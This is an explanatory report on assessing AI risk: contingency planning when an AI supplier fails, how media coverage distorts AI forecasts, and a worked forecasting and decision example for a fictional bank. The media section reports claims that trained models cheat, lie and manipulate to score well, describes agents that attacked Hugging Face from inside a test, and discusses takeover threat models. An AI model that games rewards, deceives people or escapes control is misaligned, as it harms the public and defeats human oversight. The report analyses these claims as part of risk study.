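McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,993 people in mid-2025 for *The state of AI in 2025*. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence, most often from inaccurate output. That suggests failures are common, but respondents could count anything from an embarrassing email to a serious loss. A more useful question would be whether an organisation has switched off its most important AI system in the past 12 months and kept the service running, and for how long.

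### When the main supplier fails

Suppose an insurer uses one company's model to sort 2,000 claims a day, answer customers and write software. If the supplier suddenly withdraws the model, the insurer has to work without it. If the supplier instead announces a breach, the model may still run normally, and the insurer has to decide whether to switch it off.

| When | What the insurer must know or do | Convincing evidence that it can |
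|---|---|---|
| First day | Find every process that uses the model, including through other firms' software | An inventory that staff have checked against bills and network records |
| First day | Decide whether to stop using it | A named person, with a deputy, who has made that decision in a drill |
| First day | Cancel access keys and agents' permissions | A timed test |
| First day | Identify the data that the supplier held | Logs, and contract terms on how long the supplier keeps data |
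| First day | Handle urgent claims by hand | A recent day's work without the model |
| First week | Tell regulators and affected customers | A list of legal deadlines and a practised procedure |
| First week | Move to another model | Test results for that model on the insurer's own claims |
| First week | Find and correct bad decisions | Records of which model version handled each claim |
| First week | Decide when to return to the supplier | Written conditions and a person who checks them |

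If staff can process 500 claims a day by hand, the backlog grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 7,500 by Friday evening. That may be tolerable if only 400 of each day's claims are urgent, because staff could handle all of those. But the insurer needs another way to identify the urgent claims, because the model was doing the sorting.

A replacement also needs testing. If the old model mishandled 2% of claims and the new one mishandles 5%, the switch adds 60 bad decisions a day. A trial on 50 old claims would probably not reveal the difference, since the expected numbers of errors are 1 and 2.5. With 1,000 claims, the expected numbers are 20 and 50, so the difference would be clear. The insurer can run that trial in the first week only if it has already saved the claims and the correct decisions.

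Real cases suggest the insurer may get little warning. In June 2025 the head of Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf kept some access through other companies that host Claude. This kind of backup works when a supplier drops one customer, but it fails if the supplier withdraws the model altogether. It could also fail if a regulator restricted the model, as the EU can now do in its market.

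News of a breach can also arrive late. Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, noticed an intruder on 9 November 2025. OpenAI told the public on 26 November that the stolen data included names and email addresses of customers who build software on its models. The insurer's first day could therefore come more than two weeks after the breach. If it keeps logs for only 14 days, it will already have lost those it needs most.

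Organisations have published much less about whether they could do the work by hand. IBM's figures on policies and checks cover the first row of the table at best, and an ISO certificate mostly covers the named owner and the written procedures. The insurer can get better evidence by switching off the model for one claims team on an ordinary day and timing how long it takes them to find and settle the urgent claims.

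## How do alarm and dismissal in the media distort judgement?

Most managers, ministers and voters learn about AI from the news and never read a METR report or a developer's safety framework. An accurate story can still leave them with a bad forecast if it omits who made the prediction, what would have to happen for it to come true, or how unsure the forecaster was.

### Is coverage polarised?

Media coverage is polarised when stories cluster at two extremes. People's views can cluster in the same way, but either can happen without the other. If every newspaper quotes one terrified expert and one scornful one, the coverage is polarised, but many readers may end up unsure.

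*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews several content analyses, in which researchers code articles by subject or tone and count them. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage in *The New York Times* shifted from largely optimistic to more critical stories about ethics between 1986 and 2016. Garvey and Maskal found that coverage around the world still promoted the technology but gave more prominence to inequality, surveillance and bias. Van Noort found that Chinese state-aligned media emphasised national pride and almost never mentioned risks.

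Coverage in these studies varies by period and country more than it splits into alarm and dismissal. But the evidence is old, since the *New York Times* study ends in 2016 and the review's study of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers ends in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

Studies of average tone can also miss polarisation. Fifty alarmed articles and fifty dismissive ones have the same average as a hundred neutral ones. A better study would report the distribution of tone and code separately for the pace of progress, harm and preparedness, since a journalist can be alarmed about one and calm about another.

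*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies with country and political leaning, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) extends the question to countries in the Global North and South. Both studies use a theory in which an issue becomes politicised only if, among other things, people take opposing positions on it and the media cover it intensively. The sharp rise in AI coverage meets the second condition, but it doesn't show that journalists or readers have taken opposing positions.

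Events inside the industry seem to set off many of the swings. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) attributed September's revival of the debate to warnings from the industry, and November's wave followed METR's report on Anthropic. Two episodes are too few to establish a general pattern, but a reader who notices a rise in frightening headlines should first check whether several come from the same announcement.

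Heated coverage is also a poor guide to public feeling. At the end of 2025 only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, far fewer than forecasters had expected. Technology was therefore a low priority for the public, but people can still disagree sharply about something they rarely think about.

### The case for alarm

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from people's ratings, later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures he gave in a personal capacity, he made an unusually full case that AI could soon escape human control (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

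Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. That could lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He concludes that a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed.

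The two missing elements are a large part of what would make such an attack a takeover. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for his claim that developers can lose control of agents than for his claim about what the agents would then try to do. But his advice to slow down now doesn't depend on his dates being right. If safeguards take three years to build and clear warning signs appear only one year ahead, a government that waits for the signs will finish them two years late.

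### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects spread slowly. Someone has to turn a capable model into a product, firms have to reorganise their work around it, and people have to learn when to trust it. Each step takes longer in hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, AI can still transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades, which gives people time to adapt.

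Gaps between what models can do and how people use them support this position. *Придется жить на пособия*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, reports that AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but that people use it for only 33%. The earlier figures on company profits and software releases are also consistent with this position.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that AI is already spreading fast and that people often use it without waiting for institutions. It cites patients who consult ChatGPT instead of a doctor, a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to write code. These figures are good evidence that professions will not hold AI back for decades, but much weaker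 evidence of a transformed economy, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are predicting different effects. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment next year. It does little to reduce the danger Christiano describes, because a developer can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did so from inside a test. Faster research at Anthropic, in turn, is weak evidence that most office workers will soon lose their jobs. AI could spread slowly through the economy and still pose a serious risk inside the leading companies.

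### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to discussing catastrophe at all. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Others think such talk helps large companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and could lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will mediate all the information people receive.

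If warnings about catastrophe distract people from current harms, those who hear them should worry less about problems such as bias, fraud and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to narratives about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these narratives increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms.

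That result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. It doesn't show whether institutions divide their attention that way. If a ministry's ten AI specialists spend a year on biological weapons, the ministry has less time for biased hiring software, even if all of them worry about both. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

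*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers policy and public debate. It finds little support for the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since concern about catastrophe could still be drawing a larger share of new money, and attention to present harms might have grown even more without that concern. A study of budgets and staff time would be a better test.

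*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a simpler answer to the *Nature* editorial, asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Several of the remedies overlap. For example, a duty to report incidents would expose a biased system as well as one that had broken out of a test.

Whether regulation helps large companies depends largely on the rule. An expensive licence for every developer would protect incumbents. A reporting duty like California's, which covers only developers of the largest models, puts the cost mainly on the companies that are supposed to benefit. A critic can therefore be right that a particular law favours large companies without showing that the risk it addresses is imaginary.

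### How a sound finding becomes a bad forecast

Choosing the most extreme forecaster is an easy way to distort a story. UNIAN's article opens with a prediction by Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that superhuman AI could arrive in 15 months and that nearly everyone will eventually depend on state benefits. Lin said this was his personal view, and he expects a considerable delay between AI becoming able to do people's jobs and mass redundancies. The article doesn't mention until about halfway through that Anthropic's own economists had found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

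Journalists' choice of sources can distort the picture of what forecasters think. Suppose 18 of 20 forecasters give an event a 15% chance, one gives it 95% and one gives it 1%, for an average of about 18%. A journalist looking for an alarming story calls the forecaster who said 95%, another looking for a debunking calls the one who said 1%, and a third looking for balance calls both, so none of them speaks to anyone who holds the usual view.

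Media coverage can also report a number without its definition or conditions. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time frame. A 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance within a century is about 0.1% a year, and a government might reasonably respond differently to the two. On TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey's 10% also includes a permanent and severe loss of human power, which people could survive.

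Headlines can distort a forecast by leaving out its conditions. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. "Expert gives humanity a 50% chance" would misreport him, whatever his overall estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of such recklessness, and a 15% risk of takeover otherwise, gets an overall risk of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 15%, or about 26%. Christiano's own overall figure may well be higher, because he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

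In January 2026, The Independent reported that the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The headline, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, left out the delay and instead used a warning from Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford. It also left out his condition that the warning applied if people failed to make AI safe. Barez disagreed with the project's timeline.

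The article also presents 2027 as the most likely year in *AI 2027*, and the revision as a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, pointed out that his own dates had been later than 2027 from the start. By April the AI Futures Project was moving dates earlier again, partly because Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". Readers who had seen only single dates would have thought that the forecast had failed and then been revived. The full range would have shown them that 2027 had been a real possibility throughout.

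Vivid detail makes a scenario easier to believe. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objects that AI 2027 came with no estimate of how likely the alternatives were. He compares it to an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people judged a detailed description more probable than a simpler one, even though anything that fits the detailed description must also fit the simpler one. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the previous ones, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Marcus's point applies equally to detailed stories in which the AI boom collapses. It doesn't show that fast progress is unlikely, since many different sequences of events could produce it.

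A different mistake is to judge a finding by guessing at motives instead of examining the evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published its report, so a cynic could treat the finding of rapid progress as advertising. Another cynic could conclude that Anthropic was hiding something worse, because it had redacted much of the evidence. Both explanations are possible, but neither helps anyone estimate how fast AI is progressing.

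A claim that rests on the speaker's word deserves less weight when the speaker has a motive to make it. If a company would announce rapid progress 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should still raise the odds that progress is rapid, but only by a factor of 1.5. Evidence that others can check deserves more weight than such an announcement. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, but became convinced of it.

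### When one release looks like a stall

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some reporters concluded that AI progress had stalled. Comparing the new model with its immediate predecessors could easily give that impression. METR later estimated that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 61 times GPT-4's but only 1.8 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before GPT-5. When a company releases models more often, each one looks less impressive, even if progress over the year is just as fast.

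A 1.8-fold gain in that period means doubling roughly every four and a half months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. The intervals for the two models overlap, so this is weak evidence of a speed-up, but it is not evidence of a stall. The ECI supports the critics slightly more. From o1 to GPT-5, the leading score rose by about 11.5 points a year, somewhat below the 15-point trend that Epoch AI measured after April 2024 but above the earlier rate of about eight. It was therefore defensible in August 2025 to say that progress may have slowed a little. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours.

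Random variation alone will produce both alarming and dismissive stories, even when AI progresses at a constant rate. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, a new leading model appears every four months, and each model's score has a typical error of three points. The average gain per release is five points, but about one release in six will appear to gain a point or less, and about one in eight will appear to gain ten or more. A journalist who writes about every release will soon have both an apparent plateau and an apparent explosion to report.

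In a real example from February 2026, METR's first estimates were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the forum post *ai 157 burn the boats*. Measured from Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the first figure implies a doubling about every seven weeks and the second a doubling in more than eight months. The post mocks people who had predicted a levelling-off two weeks earlier, but concedes that the results are very noisy, that software problems may have held Codex back, and that the sceptics could be right next time.

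### From "twice as fast" to superintelligence next year

METR's November finding concerned one company and well-specified tasks. Within two weeks, news outlets were basing headlines about the end of human control on it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* stayed close to the finding. In Sweden, Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* said the report was spreading terror. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in the military news site Defense One, had the most extreme headline.

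| Source | Title or headline | Text |
|---|---|---|
| METR | An "independent assessment" of acceleration at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| NDTV | Anthropic is "rapidly accelerating" development | Limits the finding to well-specified tasks; mentions redactions and disagreement within METR |
| The Indian Express | How Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development | Gives the 95% interval; explains that people remain in control |
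| Omni | A new report "awakens terror" | The doubling, followed by Lifland's fear that humanity could lose control within 3 to 12 months |
| Croxton | Experts: superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" | The summary mentions a potential runaway loop |

Omni's headline attached the fear of one forecaster, Lifland, to METR's report. In a review published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Lifland was worried about future models, so the review doesn't refute that fear, but a reader needs both to understand what METR found.

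The finding leads to superintelligence next year only if the doubling is real, AI is its main cause, the gains compound quickly, and nobody slows the process down. A reader might give these conditions probabilities of 85%, 80%, 30% and 75%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes the chance of superintelligence by this route about 15%. Raising only the third figure to 70% gives about 36%. The third condition matters most to the headline but has the least evidence behind it. METR has direct evidence on the first two conditions, while on the third it has mainly its tentative finding that no bottleneck was likely within 12 months.

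Cotra kept this condition in her subtitle, which begins "If acceleration compounds", and she calls the extrapolation naive there. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks the situation looks grim but still lists ways it might not happen: companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than expected.

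"Experts say" in Croxton's headline is also a poor description of the field. Ryan Greenblatt used almost the same words as the headline's quotation, according to Rodriguez, but he was admitting that he had expected much less speed-up this year. METR's report has made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gives about a one-in-three chance that companies build it within a year. The LEAP panel answered before the report, and some of its experts would surely give earlier dates now, but the median expert expected AGI, a lower bar, only around 2050 if it comes this century.

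The best-known voices are also closely connected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. In her article, Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. All five were responding to the same report. People who work on the same subject should talk to each other, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.7, their five opinions are worth about 1.3 independent ones by the earlier formula.

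Mother Jones handles the alarm better than most outlets. It quotes the frightening predictions, then explains that predicting the overthrow of a government by next May is an outlier even in this community, where the usual view is that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

The report is just as easy to dismiss. A sceptic can point out that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, or cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from a larger model and estimates a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Ord's objection is a good one and makes a doubling less certain, but his estimate still means that progress is 40% faster than before. Shlegeris responds that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Outsiders can't check that, so the redactions justify a wider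 range of estimates, including low ones, but not an assumption that the speed-up is zero.

### Why splitting the difference fails

Readers who distrust both camps can still be misled if they settle halfway between them, because either camp can move the midpoint by exaggerating. If one camp gives superintelligence by 2030 a 90% chance and the other gives 2%, the midpoint is 46%. If the second camp cut its figure to zero for effect, the midpoint would fall to 45% although nothing in the world had changed. The halfway point also depends on the method of averaging. For the original two forecasts, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 30%, not 46%.

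A calibrated estimate has to come from evidence about the event, because the truth doesn't tend to lie between the two loudest opinions. Benjamin Todd's benchmark forecasts were far too low partly because he took a midpoint between the old trend and the new one. In other cases the slower trend will prove more accurate, as it did for carbon capture and hydrogen in the 2022 tournament.

Often the camps are answering different questions. On TVW, Scher warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and LeCun warned that a few companies could control what people read. Both could be right, and there is no halfway point between their claims. Some people hold positions that neither camp represents. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) think that the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight, not panic. Their case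 doesn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive.

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence clearly favours one. For example, OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a story that gave equal weight to the investigators and to someone who simply doubted the attack would mislead readers. False consensus is the opposite mistake, when a journalist presents one group's opinion as the settled view of a field. Examples include the alarmed claim that "experts say superintelligence may arrive next year" and the dismissive claim that "experts agree that AI is overhyped".

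A journalist may need to correct for both false balance and false certainty in the same story. Anthropic has almost certainly been improving its models faster than before, and a journalist can report that without looking for someone to deny it. It is much less certain that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, and informed people disagree widely about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027. Giving both sides equal space would make the first claim look too doubtful, but the last would look too certain if the story presented all three as one "finding".

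### Reporting uncertainty

Ranges and conditions needn't make a story sound evasive, though an editor may fear they will. The Indian Express article, for example, leads with the doubling, then gives METR's interval and describes the redactions. This gives hurried readers a usable number and lets anyone making a plan see how wrong it might be.

The word "may" is too vague, because it fits a 2% chance as well as a 90% chance. "One researcher sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year" is about as long as Croxton's headline and far more informative. It also makes clear that the estimate is one person's, so readers can ask about his record and look for others who disagree.

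A range such as METR's 1.3 to 3 conveys one team's uncertainty about a single quantity well, but it can misrepresent disagreement between groups. If one group expects superintelligence in 2027 and another expects it decades later, a range from 2027 to 2060 might suggest that everybody is unsure, when many people on each side are fairly confident. Zvi also asks what event the revised timelines refer to. This matters because one person may mean an automated researcher and another a machine that outperforms all of humanity. A journalist can address both problems in two sentences by giving each group's date for the same milestone and the assumption behind their disagreement.

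## How can a reader turn this evidence into a judgement and a plan?

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to rebuild its computer systems so that an intruder who breaks into one can't reach the others. It needs to know how likely AI is to become much better at hacking before the work is finished, what an attack would cost, and how late it can start rebuilding. The bank and its figures are fictional. The same procedure would suit a ministry planning a law or a student choosing a degree.

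### From a vague question to a recorded forecast

1. Define the event and the date. The bank uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calls progress fast if the leading public score rises by more than 20 points during 2027, on trend if it rises by 10 to 20, and slow if it rises by less than 10.
2. Start from a base rate or a trend. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so "on trend" gets the largest share.
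3. List the independent evidence, grouping together items that come from the same origin.
4. Discount sources that have an interest in the answer or that nobody can check.
5. State a distribution. The bank starts with 20% for fast progress, 50% for on-trend progress and 30% for slow progress.
6. Say in advance what would change the forecast, and by roughly how much.
7. Record the forecast with its reasons, and score it when the date arrives.

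The first step is a compromise, because the index measures general capability and the bank cares about hacking. The bank should record that weakness and decide which measure it will use if Epoch AI changes the index or stops publishing it.

A forecast that extends the past trend is a good starting point and hard to improve on. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 1,085 people forecast 398 events over eight months with help from statistical models. Simple models that extended past data tended to do better than complex ones built for a particular topic, partly because few questions had resolved early enough to test the complex ones. Skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecast also did better than those who saw only the past data.

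The third step usually makes the list of evidence much shorter. METR's November report, Anthropic's share filing and the headlines about both rely largely on Anthropic's records, so the bank should treat them as one item. Answers from AI models need the same care. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well models infer what their teammates intend, in settings that included a cooperative card game. The best model was wrong 11% of the time. If three copies had made independent mistakes, all three would have misread a teammate about 0.15% of the time. All three did so 9% of the time, which suggests that an analyst who asks the same chatbot three times gets little more than one opinion.

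When discounting a source, the bank should ask how likely the source would be to make the same claim if the claim were false, and shouldn't be swayed by how thorough the explanation looks. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that people gave much higher marks to longer explanations of forecasts, although length was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

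The bank will learn little from scoring one forecast about 2027. It should add questions that can be answered within months, such as whether a named model will appear by March, and record the reasons for each forecast so that it can later judge whether a correct one came from good reasoning or luck.

### Do training, teams and frequent updating help?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught people to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and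 avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

The table gives average Brier scores, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
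| Superforecasters in teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle period, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork without training lowered it by about 18%. Trained teams did 28% better than untrained individuals. The superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained individuals, but this comparison wasn't randomised. Mellers and colleagues had picked the 60 best performers from the first year, who then made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The superforecasters' advantage therefore combines ability, effort and skilled teammates, and a firm can't expect the same result from grouping any 12 employees into a team.

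The evidence for training is weaker than the table suggests. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) puts its benefit at about 8–10% in each of the tournament's four seasons. But when Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained and 199 untrained people who were new to a season, the groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. A study of that size could easily miss a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, though probably not one of a third. Training did make people use more statistics and facts in their explanations. An hour of training is short enough to be worth trying, but the bank should check its staff's scores before assuming that it worked.

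Teams seem to improve forecasts mostly by reducing noise, meaning random inconsistency between one forecast and the next. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary, gives this as the main finding of a 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, and describes the effect of teams as large and the effect of training as small. The bank could get some of this benefit by having three people write separate forecasts and then discuss the differences.

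Atanasov and colleagues found that, among 515 forecasters, those who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, against 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. People who made small changes mostly needed only small ones because their first forecasts were better, so the result isn't a reason to hold back when the news is big. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if everyone had made smaller changes, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making every change 20–30% larger improved it by only 0.3%.

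The habit of looking at the evidence often is worth copying. But Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where information arrives in a few large pieces, such as drug trials. AI is partly like that, since a single report on unreleased models can contain months of news. The tournament's typical question also closed within about three months, far sooner than most questions about AGI.

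AI assistants might help too, but the evidence is thin. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes small groups that forecast sports results with AI agents taking part. Groups with agents did better than human-only groups on one type of question, but the difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050). Yet 89% of participants thought business teams would want such agents for forecasting, which is much more enthusiasm than that result justifies.

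### A worked update

All the numbers in this example are invented. The bank has given fast progress a probability of 20%, on-trend progress 50% and slow progress 30%. An outside evaluator then publishes a partly redacted review that reports acceleration at a leading developer. The bank estimates that the chance of seeing such a report is 60% if progress will be fast, 30% if it will be on trend and 10% if it will be slow. These figures are called likelihoods, and they don't have to add up to 100%, because each assumes a different pace of progress.

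By Bayes' rule,

new probability = (old probability × likelihood) / (sum of these products for all the possibilities)

| | Fast | On trend | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Likelihood of the report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| New probability | 40% | 50% | 10% | 100% |

The report doubles the probability of fast progress and cuts that of slow progress to a third. On-trend progress is still the most likely outcome, so a headline giving only that part of the bank's new forecast would not show either change.

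The total of 0.30 is the probability the bank gave to seeing such a report. If the review had appeared without reporting acceleration, the probability of fast progress should have fallen to 0.08 / 0.70, or about 11%. Writing down both results beforehand is a useful check. Someone who would move from 20% to 40% after an alarming review but stay at 20% after a reassuring one isn't weighing the evidence fairly, because her estimate can only rise.

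The bank may not fully trust the review, because the developer removed much of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report, and the evaluator could be mistaken. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the published conclusion reflects the facts. If it doesn't, the bank would see the same report with probability 0.3 whatever the pace of progress. The likelihood of the report under fast progress becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45, and the same calculation gives the other two likelihoods.

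| Trust in the review | Likelihoods (fast, on trend, slow) | New probabilities (fast, on trend, slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 50% | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| 25% | 0.375, 0.30, 0.25 | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| None | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 20%, 50%, 30% |

As trust falls, the likelihoods get closer to each other and the forecast changes less. When they are equal, the bank learns nothing from the report. A redacted report from a competent evaluator probably belongs in the middle rows, so it still justifies changing the forecast, but by less than a fully trusted report would.

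Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. If the bank fully trusts the review and then treats a newspaper article about it as a second, equally strong report, its estimate of the probability of fast progress rises from 40% to 60%. The estimate should stay at 40%, because the article contains no new evidence.

### From a probability to a decision

The rebuilt system would take a year to finish and cost, say, 10 million. If AI progress is fast, the bank expects to lose 100 million to an attack, and the rebuild would halve that loss. If progress is on trend or slow, the bank loses nothing to an attack and the money spent on the rebuild is wasted.

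The expected saving is the probability of fast progress times 50. At 20% it is 10, exactly the cost, so the bank breaks even. At 40% it is 20, and the safeguard is worth building, with an expected net gain of 10. In general, building makes sense when

probability of the harm > cost of the safeguard / loss it would prevent

Here the threshold is 10 / 50, or 20%. Even if the bank puts only 25% trust in the review, its probability is 25%, which is above the threshold, so it should build. Two directors who disagree about the redactions can therefore agree on what to do, unless one of them thinks the review is worthless.

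If the safeguard cost 15, the threshold would be 30%. A director who fully trusted the review would build the safeguard, one who gave the review half weight would break even, and one who gave it a quarter weight would refuse. It would then be worth paying for better evidence, such as a test of whether current AI agents can get through the bank's defences.

### Lead time, reversible steps and trigger points

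It is now December 2026. Suppose fast progress would bring the attack in June 2028. The safeguard takes a year to build, so the bank must start by June 2027. That deadline matters more than the date of the attack because it is the last date on which the bank can still decide to build the safeguard in time.

Waiting until then can be valuable. If a reliable sign in March 2027 will show whether progress is fast, the bank can wait for it and spend the 10 only if progress is fast. With a 40% chance of fast progress, the expected net gain is 0.4 × (50 − 10), or 16, compared with 10 for building now. But if the sign won't appear until September 2027, waiting for it means the bank will finish the safeguard three months after the attack.

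Small, reversible steps can let an organisation delay a larger decision. Suppose the bank spends 2 of the 10 now on a design and choosing a contractor, which shortens the remaining work to nine months. It can then wait for the September sign and still finish by June 2028. Its expected net gain is 0.4 × (50 − 8) − 2, or 14.8. If progress is slow, the bank loses only 2. This calculation assumes that the sign is reliable and arrives on time. A bank that doubts either assumption has more reason to build now.

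A trigger point is an observation that starts an action the bank has already agreed on. For example, "If the leading ECI score has risen by at least 14 points between January and the end of August 2027, the chief risk officer will order the remaining work within two weeks." The rule names a measurement, a date, a person and an action. Agreeing on it beforehand makes it harder for a director to explain away an inconvenient result. The OpenAI staff who saw warning signs in May 2026 apparently had no rule that led to an effective response.

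One unusually large model could raise the index and set off the trigger without any lasting change in pace, so the bank might add a second sign, such as AI agents breaking into a copy of the bank's systems. It would then have to choose whether to act on either sign or wait for both. A false alarm would waste 8, the cost of the remaining work, while missing fast progress would forgo a net gain of 42. The bank can therefore tolerate about five false alarms for each real case it catches, and should probably act on either sign.

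The bank should also agree on what would make it stop. If the index has barely moved by August, it can cancel the contractor and spend the money elsewhere. For the same reason, a developer's plan should include a rule for restarting work, but OpenAI's framework had none for its Critical level.

### When a single probability is too precise

The bank's 20% looks more exact than it is, because nobody has a long record of similar cases to base it on. Two sensible analysts could easily start from 10% and 30%. Many questions about very capable AI involve what researchers call deep uncertainty, which means that people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

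One response is to use imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of values instead of one. The bank updates each value in the range separately. If it starts with 10% to 30% for fast progress, keeps the other two outcomes in their original proportion and fully trusts the review, it ends with about 23% to 53%. The whole range is above the 20% threshold, so every analyst should want to build. If trust in the review could also be as low as 50%, the range widens to 16% to 53%. The bank then can't decide from the range alone, because building has an expected loss of 2 at the bottom and an expected gain of nearly 17 at the top.

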